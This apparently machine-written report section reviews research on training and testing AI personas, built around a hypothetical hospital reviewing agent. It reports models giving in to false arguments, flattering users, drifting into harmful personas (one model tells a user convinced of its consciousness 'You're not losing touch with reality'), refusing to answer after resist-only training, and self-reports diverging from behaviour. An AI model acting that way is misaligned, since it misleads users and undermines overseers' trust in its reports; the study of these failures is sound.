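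Kruijssen and Emmons conclude that fine-tuning changes an agent's communication style but not its personality. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the training examples targeted style and the personality instructions stayed in the prompt throughout. Different examples could well have changed the agent's traits too. Still, the result suggests that the hospital could use a small set of training examples to give Maren her brief, formal manner and keep her traits in a prompt it can edit.

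### Labels that switch a trained trait on

Developers can also train traits into a model's weights in a form they can switch on and off. Each training example carries a label, called a trait token, that names a trait and its level, such as high openness or low agreeableness. The model learns to associate the label with a way of talking, and putting the same label in its instructions later brings that behaviour back.

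The method comes from one of the earlier attempts to train personality. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, wanted examples based on how people actually write, so they started with about 850,000 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores. They fine-tuned five small models on the posts, one for each trait, and used them to influence another model as it wrote replies in everyday social situations. At each word, the software added the two models' scores for every possible next word:

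$z = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{expert}}$

A larger $\gamma$ gives the trait model more influence. The result was 100,000 short dialogues, which show each trait at a high and a low level for every situation. The researchers used the dialogues to train two Llama 3 models by supervised fine-tuning or preference training. In preference training, the worse answer in each pair showed the opposite level of the trait.

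Training helped most where prompting had worked poorly. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, a prompt for low agreeableness brought the 8-billion-parameter model down only to 2.4, while supervised fine-tuning brought it to 1.2 and preference training to 1.0. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the prompt brought the score to 1.5, and neither form of training lowered it further. Training a large model to be less agreeable may therefore add little over prompting, at least as questionnaires measure the trait.

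Preference training sometimes damaged other skills. Without a personality, the larger model averaged 59.8% on mathematics tests. Preference training for high neuroticism cut this to 22.1%, while supervised fine-tuning for the same trait left it at 59.4%. The supervised models also improved greatly on commonsense questions, whichever trait they were trained for. This suggests that most of the gain came from the training rather than the personality, but there was no same-data control to show how much.

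#### A classmate whose traits change with the task

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI Peer in Collaborative Mathematics Learning*, used trait tokens to build an agent that acts as a student's classmate. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the *BIG5-CHAT* framework. A separate classifier reads the recent conversation and decides which phase the student has reached, and the software chooses the tokens to match:

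| Phase | Traits switched on |
|---|---|
| Planning | High openness |
| Working on the problem | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion |
| Reflecting when progress stalls | High conscientiousness, low neuroticism |

Seven researchers tried the agent for about 20 minutes each, playing a student learning quadratic equations. One found its personality steady, while another called it "surface level" and thought it changed with whatever the user typed. Several were troubled that the agent agreed with wrong answers. The cause could be the agreeableness token, the instruction not to act as an authority or the small model's weak mathematics. The study didn't test a version without the tokens, so it can't show which of these was responsible or whether the tokens affected the conversations at all. *BIG5-CHAT* trained each trait separately, so its results don't show how well four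 tokens work together.

Maren could use the same mechanism to become warmer after a decision without becoming more agreeable while making it. But anyone who can edit her instructions can also change the tokens, so the tokens need the same protection as the rest of the system prompt.

### Separate copies for separate roles

A group of agents can run on one model with different prompts, or each agent can have its own trained copy. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-step procedure to train separate copies as generators, which propose answers, and critics, which revise them.

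1. Make three generators and three critics from the same model.
2. Have the generators answer a mathematics problem. Each critic then reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised one. A majority vote decides the group's answer.
3. Train each generator on those of its own first answers that matched the vote.
4. Train each critic on debates in which its position ended up matching the vote, including some that began with a different answer and some that began with the same one.

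The separate data keeps the agents distinct. Each copy learns only from its own successful answers, so a small accidental difference can grow. The researchers illustrate this with a simple model in which an agent's skills in several topics, $S_i$, add up to 1. Training multiplies each skill by $1 + S_i$ and then rescales them so that they add up to 1 again. An agent that starts with skills of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 moves to about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29 after one round, and continues to specialise.

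The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics after one round of training. Every version used debate, and most figures have a standard error of about 2 points.

| Model | No training | One trained model in every role | Separate generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 4B | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.6% | 52.4% | 57.4% |

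Training separate copies worked better than training a single model for all four models, although the individual gains are not much larger than the error. The advantage grew with more rounds. Over five rounds, Phi-3 rose from 58.8% to 66.0% with separate copies, while a single trained model stopped improving after the first round and then declined. The separate copies' answers also stayed varied, while the single model's became more alike.

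On Llama 3, the researchers also gave each agent a label and a sentence describing its role, such as "a generation agent tasked with creating a solution". Agents prompted this way scored 50.8%, no better than in ordinary debate. This result fits the earlier finding that professional labels alone add nothing, though a prompt with a detailed procedure might have done better.

#### What the critics learn about changing an answer

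A critic's training data includes both cases where it should change its answer and cases where it should keep it:

$D_{\text{critic}} = w\,D_{\text{changed}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{kept}}$

The weight $w$ sets the balance between them. This resembles what Maren needs, but the majority vote decides which answer counts as right. If two agents are wrong and talk a third out of the correct answer, that debate goes into the third agent's data as a successful correction. The method could therefore teach conformity whenever the majority is unreliable. A hospital with known verdicts could use them to select the examples instead. Subramaniam and colleagues did not measure capitulation or correction rates.

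The method takes a lot of computing power because the developer has to train and run several models. With the open models, it used 120 to 240 gigabytes of GPU memory.

### Rewarding consistency over a whole conversation

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training use fixed texts, but in a real conversation each reply affects what the other person says next. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between static and interactive tasks. A model can imitate Maren well in each single reply and still drift from her over 20 replies.

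In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on conversations as they unfolded, using a judge model to score every reply automatically. An earlier method had relied on a small set of contradictions that people labelled by hand. The models played a patient with a mental health condition, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a partner in casual conversation. Untrained models tended to drop these characters quickly. Simulated patients recovered after a few kind words, and in earlier work a teacher persuaded a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach.

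The researchers defined three measures of consistency. The first is the share of replies that fit the written persona, and the second is the share that contradict nothing the agent said earlier:

$C_{\text{persona}} = \dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{earlier}} = \dfrac{1}{T-1}\displaystyle\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$

Here $P$ is the persona, $r_t$ is the reply at turn $t$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the two texts consistent and 0 otherwise. The third measure uses questions about the persona to test whether the answers implied by the conversation still match the original description.

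The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B using the first measure as the reward. Consistency with the persona rose, relative to the untrained model, by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. Reinforcement learning also beat supervised fine-tuning and an offline preference method on all three tasks, and consistency stayed high in longer conversations. Because the same kind of score served as both reward and test, the model may partly have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. The researchers report that human ratings of ten conversations also improved.

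#### Consistency and justified changes of mind

This method comes closest to the report's main question, because a student who keeps to a learning style despite the teacher's pressure is resisting a form of persuasion. But the reward doesn't distinguish good reasons for changing from bad ones, so it may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge.

The second measure would be a particular problem for Maren because it penalises justified changes of mind. If she says a dose is unsafe, then sees a new blood test and withdraws the warning, her reply scores 0 because it contradicts her first statement. The first measure could also penalise her if the judge reads only that Maren is disagreeable and doesn't see the new evidence. Before using either measure as a reward, the hospital should include the rule for withdrawing a warning in the written persona,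 show the judge the whole conversation, and check that sound corrections get full marks.

### Comparing the methods

None of these training experiments measured both capitulation and correction, so a developer can compare the methods more confidently on cost and durability than on resistance to pressure. Durability also depends on later training, which can shift a model's character even when it is for an unrelated task. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and measured manipulative, narcissistic and callous tendencies. Small and medium amounts of training mostly caused no clear change. With more training, the character drifted less under a preference method called ORPO and under methods that limited how far the model could move from its starting point. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the choice of layers to train also affects how far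 an unsafe persona spreads.

| Method | Cost | Durability | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A few lines of text | Often gives way when a user asks the model to drop the role | Many tests, with effects that vary by model and wording |
| Steering | Access to the model's internals and about 2,000 answers per trait | Lasted well on two of three models; stops when the operator removes the vector | Tested against requests to drop the role, not against false arguments |
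| Preference pairs and self-reflections | A larger model to write answers, then two stages of training | Survived requests to drop the role and out-of-character replies | Not tested against false arguments |
| PerMix-RLVR | Problems with checkable answers and repeated sampling | The steadier accuracy is in the weights; the persona is in the prompt | Not tested against false arguments |
| Trait tokens | Labelled dialogues and one round of fine-tuning | Depends on the tokens in the instructions | Seven interviews; the agent sometimes accepted wrong answers |
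| Separate copies for each role | Several models to train and run | Copies stayed distinct over five rounds of training | Critics may learn to follow a wrong majority |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | Whole conversations, with a judge scoring each reply | Stayed consistent in longer conversations | Characters hold firmer, but may also reject good reasons to change |

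## Testing whether the persona shows in behaviour and lasts

Whichever method the hospital uses, the easiest way to check the result is to ask Maren about herself. But she may say that she never gives in to pressure, then withdraw a correct warning as soon as a doctor objects. She can easily describe her character consistently because the description is in her prompt or her training examples and nobody is disagreeing with her. In an argument, her answer also depends on the doctor's claim, the model's uncertainty about the dose and its general habit of agreeing with users, and any of these can outweigh the description of her as stubborn.

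People's descriptions of themselves are also imperfect guides to their behaviour. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites evidence that people's questionnaire scores and measured behaviour correlate at only about 0 to 0.20, even when both concern the same trait.

### Questionnaires and conduct

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, meaning self-control and persistence towards goals. The models had ordinary system prompts and no assigned character. The researchers then measured the models' conduct in four ways:

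- Risk-taking: how many of 32 cards the model turned over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- Stereotyping: whether it paired names from different social groups with favourable or unfavourable words.
- Honesty: whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it gave the same confidence when it reviewed its answer.
- Sycophancy: whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user stated the opposite view.

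For each pairing of a trait with a task, the researchers checked whether the relationship ran in the same direction as in people. Agreeable people, for example, tend to conform more. Only about 24% of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

No trait did clearly better than chance. The share of relationships that were in the same direction as in humans ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Openness was related to stereotyping, sycophancy and one of the honesty measures in the expected direction, but the individual results were rarely significant. Of the 12 models, only Qwen3 235B clearly beat chance, at 82%.

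Han and colleagues then prompted the same models to be agreeable, using three kinds of wording, and tested which measures predicted whether the persona was present. Self-reported agreeableness predicted it strongly, with standardised regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4. The coefficients for sycophancy were between −0.05 and 0.32, where 0 means no association. A persona high in self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not risk-taking.

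At least one wording of the persona had a significant effect on sycophancy. A small effect would also fit the results of Shah and colleagues, whose more agreeable personas agreed with users only slightly more often. The prompts consisted of trait words, and Xu and colleagues had found that naming a trait had much less effect than telling an agent how to respond to disagreement.

#### Asking about the behaviour itself

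The Big Five traits may be too broad to predict a particular act. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to turn cards carefully in the card game. The questions follow the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that a person's attitudes, sense of what others expect and sense of control shape their intentions, and that these intentions predict what they do.

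Within one conversation, answers to these questions correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The best Big Five traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. But the questionnaire answers were still in the models' context during the tasks. When the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the correlation fell sharply for sycophancy but persisted for honesty.

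Asking a model about its behaviour can change the behaviour a tester wants to measure. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. If the hospital asks Maren whether she will stand by her warnings and then argues with her in the same conversation, she may hold firm only because she can still see her promise. In the same study, prompting the models with personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports.

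The gap between self-reports and behaviour also appears when the questions are written for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 statements about language models' habits, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, and compared 25 models' answers with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies. The average correlation was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it much more guarded. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at 0.40, and even that was uncertain with only 25 models.

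Contreras also had language models rate the replies. Models' self-descriptions of how well they adapt to and engage with a request correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ones. The difference is only just significant, but it is a reason to have people check some of Maren's conduct rather than rely on an automated judge. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws its evidence from agents' behaviour in real use, and the hospital could do the same with Maren's reviews once she is working.

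### The story around the task

A persona that shows in one task may not show in another. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with three text games that had the same structure but different stories. Each game had four stages, six locations and four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving. The software cleared the agent's context between stages, keeping only its last answer.

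The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B with ten personas, such as a methodical reader and a sociable learner. The personality descriptions stayed the same in every story. With seven scenarios per game and three attempts at each, this gave 1,890 sessions. To separate the two influences, they calculated

$\eta^2 = \dfrac{\text{variation in behaviour associated with the factor}}{\text{total variation in behaviour}}$

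once for the story and once for the persona. The story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. The one exception was how often Llama moved, for which the persona mattered slightly more (0.25 against 0.21).

| Story | Action it encouraged | Relationship of that action with success |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | Talking | Negative in two of three models |
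| Computer fault | Reading | Positive in all three |
| Diamond theft | Testing | Negative in two of three |

The agents seem to have followed stereotypes about doctors, technicians and detectives, often to their own disadvantage. The stereotyped behaviour persisted when Wang and colleagues replaced the action names with meaningless codes, so it did not depend on words such as "talk".

Within a story, success rates still varied by persona, from 0% to 100%. But a classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one story identified them correctly in another only 10.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

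#### Why concrete descriptions carry over

The researchers measured how well each persona carried over from one story to another. They used 16 measures to record how its behaviour differed from the average persona's in the same story, then correlated those differences between stories. A score of 1 means the persona stood out in the same way in every story, and 0 means nothing carried over. The sociable learner averaged 0.44 across the models, while a "big-picture" thinker averaged −0.13. Every game has an action that expresses a preference for conversation, but no action expresses high-level thinking.

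They tested this explanation by rewriting the sociable persona for GPT-4o. The original persona preferred "conversation" and "discussion". The rewrite described a similar character without those words, and the score fell 95%, from 0.22 to 0.01. Most of the drop came from one of the three pairs of stories. The rewrite also used phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", so obscure wording, as well as abstraction, may have lowered the score. For a persona that wanted to examine each resource once, a similar rewrite reduced the score by 57%.

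The number of action words in a description did not significantly predict how well a persona carried over, and one of the most consistent personas, a quick and intuitive learner, had none. Carry-over seems to depend on whether the description makes the agent favour a recognisable pattern of actions. The story still influenced the agent's behaviour even under a direct order to make at least 60% of actions one particular type.

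The word "meticulous" may therefore mean something different if the hospital moves Maren from reviewing prescriptions to working on equipment faults. The instruction "Open the relevant record and compare the figures before answering" gives her a specific action to take in both jobs.

### Personas that describe one behaviour

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote personas for a single disposition, the willingness to take risks. Most of their eight descriptions stated an attitude to risk and what the agent intended to do when a choice involved risk. None mentioned the game the agents would play.

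They tested each description on 50 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, or 400 agents in all. Over 120 rounds, an agent chose among nine locations. Farther locations paid more but carried a higher chance of attack by a predator, which the agent had to learn from experience. The researchers fitted each agent's choices with

$Q = s\,r^{\theta} - (1-s)\,10^{\theta}$

where $Q$ is the value of a location to the agent, $s$ is its learned chance of safety, $r$ is the reward and 10 is the loss from an attack. An agent with $\theta = 1$ is neutral towards risk, and a lower $\theta$ means more caution.

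| Description, shortened | Average $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Sees risk as unwise and leans towards the safer option | 0.00 |
| Seeks the highest average payoff and weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally, with no strong intention | 0.70 |
| Sees risk as worthwhile and leans towards the bolder option | 1.40 |

Human players averaged 0.74. Among the 250 agents on the main five-step scale, the order of the descriptions from cautious to bold had a rank correlation of 0.94 with $\theta$. The wording therefore changed the agents' behaviour as well as how they described themselves.

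The test also revealed two faults that the descriptions alone would not have shown. Agents with either of the two most cautious personas chose the safest location in every round, so the milder wording did not make them any less cautious. Agents whose persona was to seek the highest average payoff, which sounds neutral about risk, were cautious enough that the researchers used that persona as their risk-averse type.

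In a smaller pilot, naming the disposition, as in "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", worked as well as stating an intention. Both covered $\theta$ from 0 to about 1.35, while descriptions based on the Big Five covered only 0.07 to 0.92. The advantage seems to come from describing the relevant behaviour, whether as a trait or as an intention.

Playing with a partner also changed the agents' behaviour. In the main experiment, 800 agents with three of the personas played in pairs, and the outcome depended on the midpoint of the two partners' choices. The more cautious partner moved about 0.67 of a step towards the bolder one, while the bolder one moved about 0.36 of a step towards the more cautious one. A persona tested alone can therefore shift when the agent works with others, even without any argument.

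Maren's rule for keeping or withdrawing a warning already describes a specific behaviour. The hospital should test it at several levels of firmness, in case the firmest version prevents warnings from ever being withdrawn.

### How personality, role and style combine

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) measured how each part of a persona affects the impression an agent makes. They prompted GPT-5.2 with every combination of six personality settings (none, or one Big Five trait set high), three roles (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and three styles (none, emotional or rational). For each combination, they generated 20 ten-turn dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese, 2,160 in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the Big Five traits the agent seemed to show.

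For each trait, the table gives the estimated share of the variation in English scores that each factor explained. The last column adds up the effects of particular combinations of factors.

| Trait in the dialogue | Personality prompt | Role | Style | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | 21% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | 19% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | 8% |
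| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | 8% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | 12% |

Asking the agent for a rational or emotional style affected how conscientious and agreeable it seemed far more than asking for those traits did. Style, role and personality also changed one another's effects. An emotional style made a conscientious chat partner seem less conscientious but did not have this effect on a conscientious salesperson or customer. The salesperson role made most of the personalities look alike, and only the neurotic one stood out. Results were broadly similar in English and Japanese dialogues.

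These percentages depend on the settings the researchers chose, and a stronger contrast between styles would have increased the share for style. The experiment also never set a trait low, so it does not cover a disagreeable agent like Maren. The judge model scored only how the agent came across in dialogue, not its conduct, so Maren's brief, formal style could make her seem conscientious even if she skips the patient's record. A second judge model's scores were close to the first's on neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) but much less so on agreeableness (0.50).

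### Expert answers and missed instructions

A persona can show clearly in an agent's work and still make the agent less reliable. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests that asked a chatbot to act as, for example, a cardiologist or a data scientist. They made two versions of each request, with and without the role, and added the same checkable instructions to both, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences". Eight models answered, and a simulated user continued each conversation for up to five exchanges.

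A program checked whether the models followed the added instructions exactly. A judge model scored expert depth (specialist reasoning about priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases) from 1 to 5. The table shows results for six of the eight models.

| Model | Instructions followed: no persona | Instructions followed: persona | Expert depth: no persona | Expert depth: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
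| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | 2.56 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 1.99 | 2.04 |

Instruction-following fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. Expert depth rose in six of them and barely changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. In one example, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting sepsis led the model to warn that aggressive fluid treatment can endanger patients with brain injuries.

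The drop in instruction-following stayed almost the same after the researchers adjusted for answer length, so longer answers do not explain it. The drop was larger for instructions about an answer's content than for those about its format. The gain in expert depth also remained after this adjustment, and judges from three other model families confirmed it.

Whether the deeper answers that personas produced were also more correct depended on which model judged them, so these results don't contradict the earlier finding that professional labels don't reliably improve performance. Personas also led models to add unsupported details, most often statistics. This seems to have happened because the answers were longer, since the effect disappeared after the adjustment for length.

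If the hospital's software needs every review to end with "keep" or "withdraw", the missed instructions could matter more than the added depth. The developer should test whether reviews meet that requirement with and without the persona, and have a program reject any that don't.

### Drift during a conversation

A model may pass these tests in its first reply and still lose its persona later. Lu and colleagues cite research in which prompted personas weakened within a few turns as the model paid less attention to its system prompt. Models can also drift from their default persona, which post-training only loosely ties them to.

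To measure this, they used the internal activity they had recorded during role-play to define a direction called the Assistant Axis:

$v = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$

The first term is the model's average internal activity when it answers as itself, and the second is the average over all the roles it fully played. The calculation is similar to that for a persona vector, but it compares the default persona with many characters rather than one trait with its absence. A reply's position along $v$ indicates how close the model is to its default.

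#### Conversations that cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, in conversations of up to 15 turns with other models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to their default persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

Practical questions, technical explanations and requests to edit a text kept the models near the default. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, so drift is partly reversible. After Qwen had agreed to play a broker of illegal information, ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards its default, and it then refused a harmful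 request in half of the attempts.

Drift also made harmful answers more likely, though a demon character gave more of them than an angel character about equally far from the default. In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." This resembles capitulation, except that the user weakened the model's caution rather than changing its answer to a factual question.

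#### Limiting the movement

To hold a model near its default, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum position along the axis. At several layers, the software replaces the internal activity $h$ with

$h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$

Here $v$ has length 1, $h \cdot v$ is the current position and $\tau$ is the minimum. If the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the software adds $2v$ to raise the position to 5. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. Ordinary steering instead adds the same amount at every step. The researchers set $\tau$ at about the default persona's usual position.

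Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama when prompts assigned them harmful personas. It did not lower the models' overall scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the minimum, so the results may be slightly worse on other tests. When they replayed the conversation about consciousness and applied capping, Qwen answered cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour.

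The method preserves the default persona, which may not be the one a developer wants. Capping would probably leave Maren's role intact, because "reviewer" is one of the roles closest to the default, but it might make her more agreeable. Nobody has tested whether capping makes a model more likely to give in to persuasion on factual questions. A developer could try to build an axis for Maren by subtracting the average activity for other characters from the average for her, but Lu and colleagues did not test an assigned persona in this way.

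### A short test sequence

The hospital can run the cheapest test first and stop to fix the persona whenever a test fails. Each test should include the same model without the persona, and each attempt should begin in a new conversation.

1. Self-report. Ask Maren what she intends to do if a doctor objects without new evidence, and what she would do after seeing a new blood test. A wrong answer suggests that the description is unclear or that training failed. A right answer is only a reason to go on to the next test.
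2. Conduct. Without mentioning her character, run the persuasion test to find her capitulation and correction rates. Count the records she opens and check by program that her reviews follow the required format.
3. Changed context. Keep the decision and the quality of the evidence the same but change the story, for example from a hospital ward to a veterinary clinic or an equipment store. Then repeat the original task with a different style, and again with other agents present. If her conduct changes, replace the trait words in her description with actions.
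4. Long conversation. Repeat the conduct test after 15 turns of routine prescriptions, and again after 15 turns with a distressed doctor or one who keeps asking what she really is. If she fails only after the second kind, a few routine questions may bring her back, but it is safer to start a new conversation before she reviews another dose.

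## Training an agent to resist false arguments and accept sound ones

Even with a persona that passes those tests, Maren may be too easy or too hard to persuade. The hospital could train her on examples of holding firm if she withdraws correct warnings, or on examples of changing her mind if she ignores new blood test results. Training only on examples of holding firm can produce a model that rejects almost every correction, so researchers have tried training on both kinds together.

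### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, took their training data from discussions of trivia questions between two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models first answered alone, which made them more likely to disagree, and then took turns to persuade and respond.

The software generates several versions of each turn from different instructions. The persuader argues from logic, emotion or its own credibility. The responder is told either never to change its answer or that the other agent is always right. Each version starts a new branch of the conversation, which ends when the agents agree or after four turns. The score of a reply $y$ is

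$s(y) = c(y) + \displaystyle\sum_{y'} s(y')$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers the replies $y'$ that directly follow it.

Suppose an agent has the right answer and hears a false argument. One possible reply keeps the answer and leads to two more right answers, so it scores 3. Another gives in and leads to no right answers, so it scores 0. The two replies form a preference pair, with the firm one marked as better. When the agent starts with a wrong answer and hears a true argument, the reply that gives in usually scores higher.

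The two instructions for the responder work like temporary personas, one stubborn and one agreeable, and the researchers used the scores to select the cases where each behaves well. They balanced the two kinds of pair, trained models on them, and tested the models without either instruction. They also trained versions on only one kind of pair. The table gives averages over three training runs of Llama 3.1 70B.

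| | Original | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted misinformation | 60.8% | 85.8% | 15.1% | 22.7% |
| Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | 73.1% | 65.2% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy after "Are you sure?" | 40.1% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 73.4% |
| Kept a right answer against a false claim | 54.5% | 41.7% | 50.7% | 80.4% |
| Replaced a wrong answer after a true claim | 61.5% | 66.2% | 13.7% | 68.7% |

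The resist-only model's accuracy hardly changed when a user questioned it, but only because it was already low. In some runs, the model had learned to refuse to answer. The last two rows come from dialogues that already contained an answer, so they only approximate the capitulation and correction rates.

Balanced training worked less well on smaller models. Mistral 7B kept right answers more often (53.0%, up from 25.3%) but replaced wrong ones less often (59.2%, down from 65.6%). It adopted misinformation almost as often as before, and on questions about common misconceptions it did so more often (55.2%, up from 31.1%). Llama 3.1 8B also became easier to mislead on those questions.

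#### Teams of agents

The researchers then paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model. Before the 70B model was trained, the pair's accuracy on trivia was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model spoke first. In *When Order Matters*, the stronger model did better when it spoke first. The results probably differ because here both models had already answered alone, so the first to speak in the discussion was also the first to respond to the other's answer.

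Balanced training of the 70B model removed most of the effect of speaking order and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. On commonsense questions, which the training had not covered, the effect shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8.

#### What the model learned

To find out what made the trained 8B model change its answer, the researchers tried to predict its decisions. They could predict 95.9% of them from the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. How confident either speaker sounded had no clear effect.

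Comparing the two probabilities is a sensible rule for trivia, where a model may recognise an answer that it failed to recall. It is less useful when a doctor shows Maren a new blood test, because the model cannot derive the result from its training.

### DuET-PD and Holistic DPO

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested both kinds of persuasion on 1,300 questions about professional knowledge and 946 about safety. After a model answered a question, it received three messages arguing for a wrong answer if its own was right, or for the right answer if its own was wrong. Each message named an answer as correct, and most also appealed to logic, evidence, experts, authority or emotion.

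On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o abandoned 51.1% of its right answers and corrected 85.3% of its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer more than 96% of the time, whether it had been right or wrong, so it was adopting almost anything the user asserted. The seven open models abandoned 76.0% of their right answers when the user merely repeated a claim and 73.4% when the user gave logical reasons.

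#### The training objective

Holistic DPO uses the same preference loss as Open Character Training, applied to three kinds of pair:

$L_{\text{holistic}} = \dfrac{1}{N}\left(\displaystyle\sum_{\text{first answers}} L + \sum_{\text{resist}} L + \sum_{\text{relent}} L\right)$

About 1,100 first-answer pairs rewarded right answers given before anyone had argued. About 24,500 resist pairs rewarded refuting a false argument and then giving the right answer, and about 22,700 relent pairs rewarded accepting a true argument and then correcting the answer. The model's original replies served as the worse ones in each pair, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the better ones. A resist-only version left out the relent pairs.

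The table compares these methods on Llama 3.1 8B with a system prompt that told the model to be cautious but to accept correct information.

| | Original | Cautious prompt | Resist-only | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: capitulation rate | 96.7% | 94.8% | 6.6% | 73.5% |
| Knowledge: correction rate | 98.7% | 98.6% | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Safety: capitulation rate | 94.2% | 81.1% | 0.7% | 14.0% |
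| Safety: correction rate | 71.7% | 87.3% | 1.2% | 70.3% |
| Safety: right first answers | 72.0% | 72.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |

Tan and colleagues report that Holistic DPO raised accuracy under misleading safety arguments from 4.21% to 76.54%. These figures are shares of all the safety questions, including those the model got wrong at the start:

$\text{accuracy after false arguments} = \text{first accuracy} \times (1 - \text{capitulation rate})$

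If accuracy on first answers had stayed at 72.0%, final accuracy would have been about 62%. So roughly 15 of the 72 points came from better first answers, and the rest came from resistance to persuasion.

Acceptance of corrections barely changed on the safety questions, but that comparison is imprecise. The trained model initially got only about 52 of the 472 safety test questions wrong, compared with about 132 for the original model, and those 52 may have been harder. On the knowledge questions, acceptance of corrections fell by 9.3 points, and accuracy under false arguments rose only from 1.25% to 9.93%.

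The difference likely arises because a model can often recognise a dangerous answer from its wording, but has to know the subject to reject a false claim about physics or law. Llama got only 37% of the knowledge questions right at first.

More training data did not always help. When trained on a fifth of the data, the holistic model abandoned 24.6% of its right safety answers and corrected 86.4% of its wrong ones. Training on the full set reduced these rates to 14.0% and 70.3%, which slightly narrowed the gap between them. A developer should therefore save several versions during training and measure both rates on each.

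### Accepting evidence rather than true assertions

In DuET-PD, true and false messages have the same form, and some contain no reasons. Holistic DPO therefore rewards a model for accepting a true claim even when the message gives no reasons for it. Such training may teach a model to recognise right answers but not to weigh evidence.

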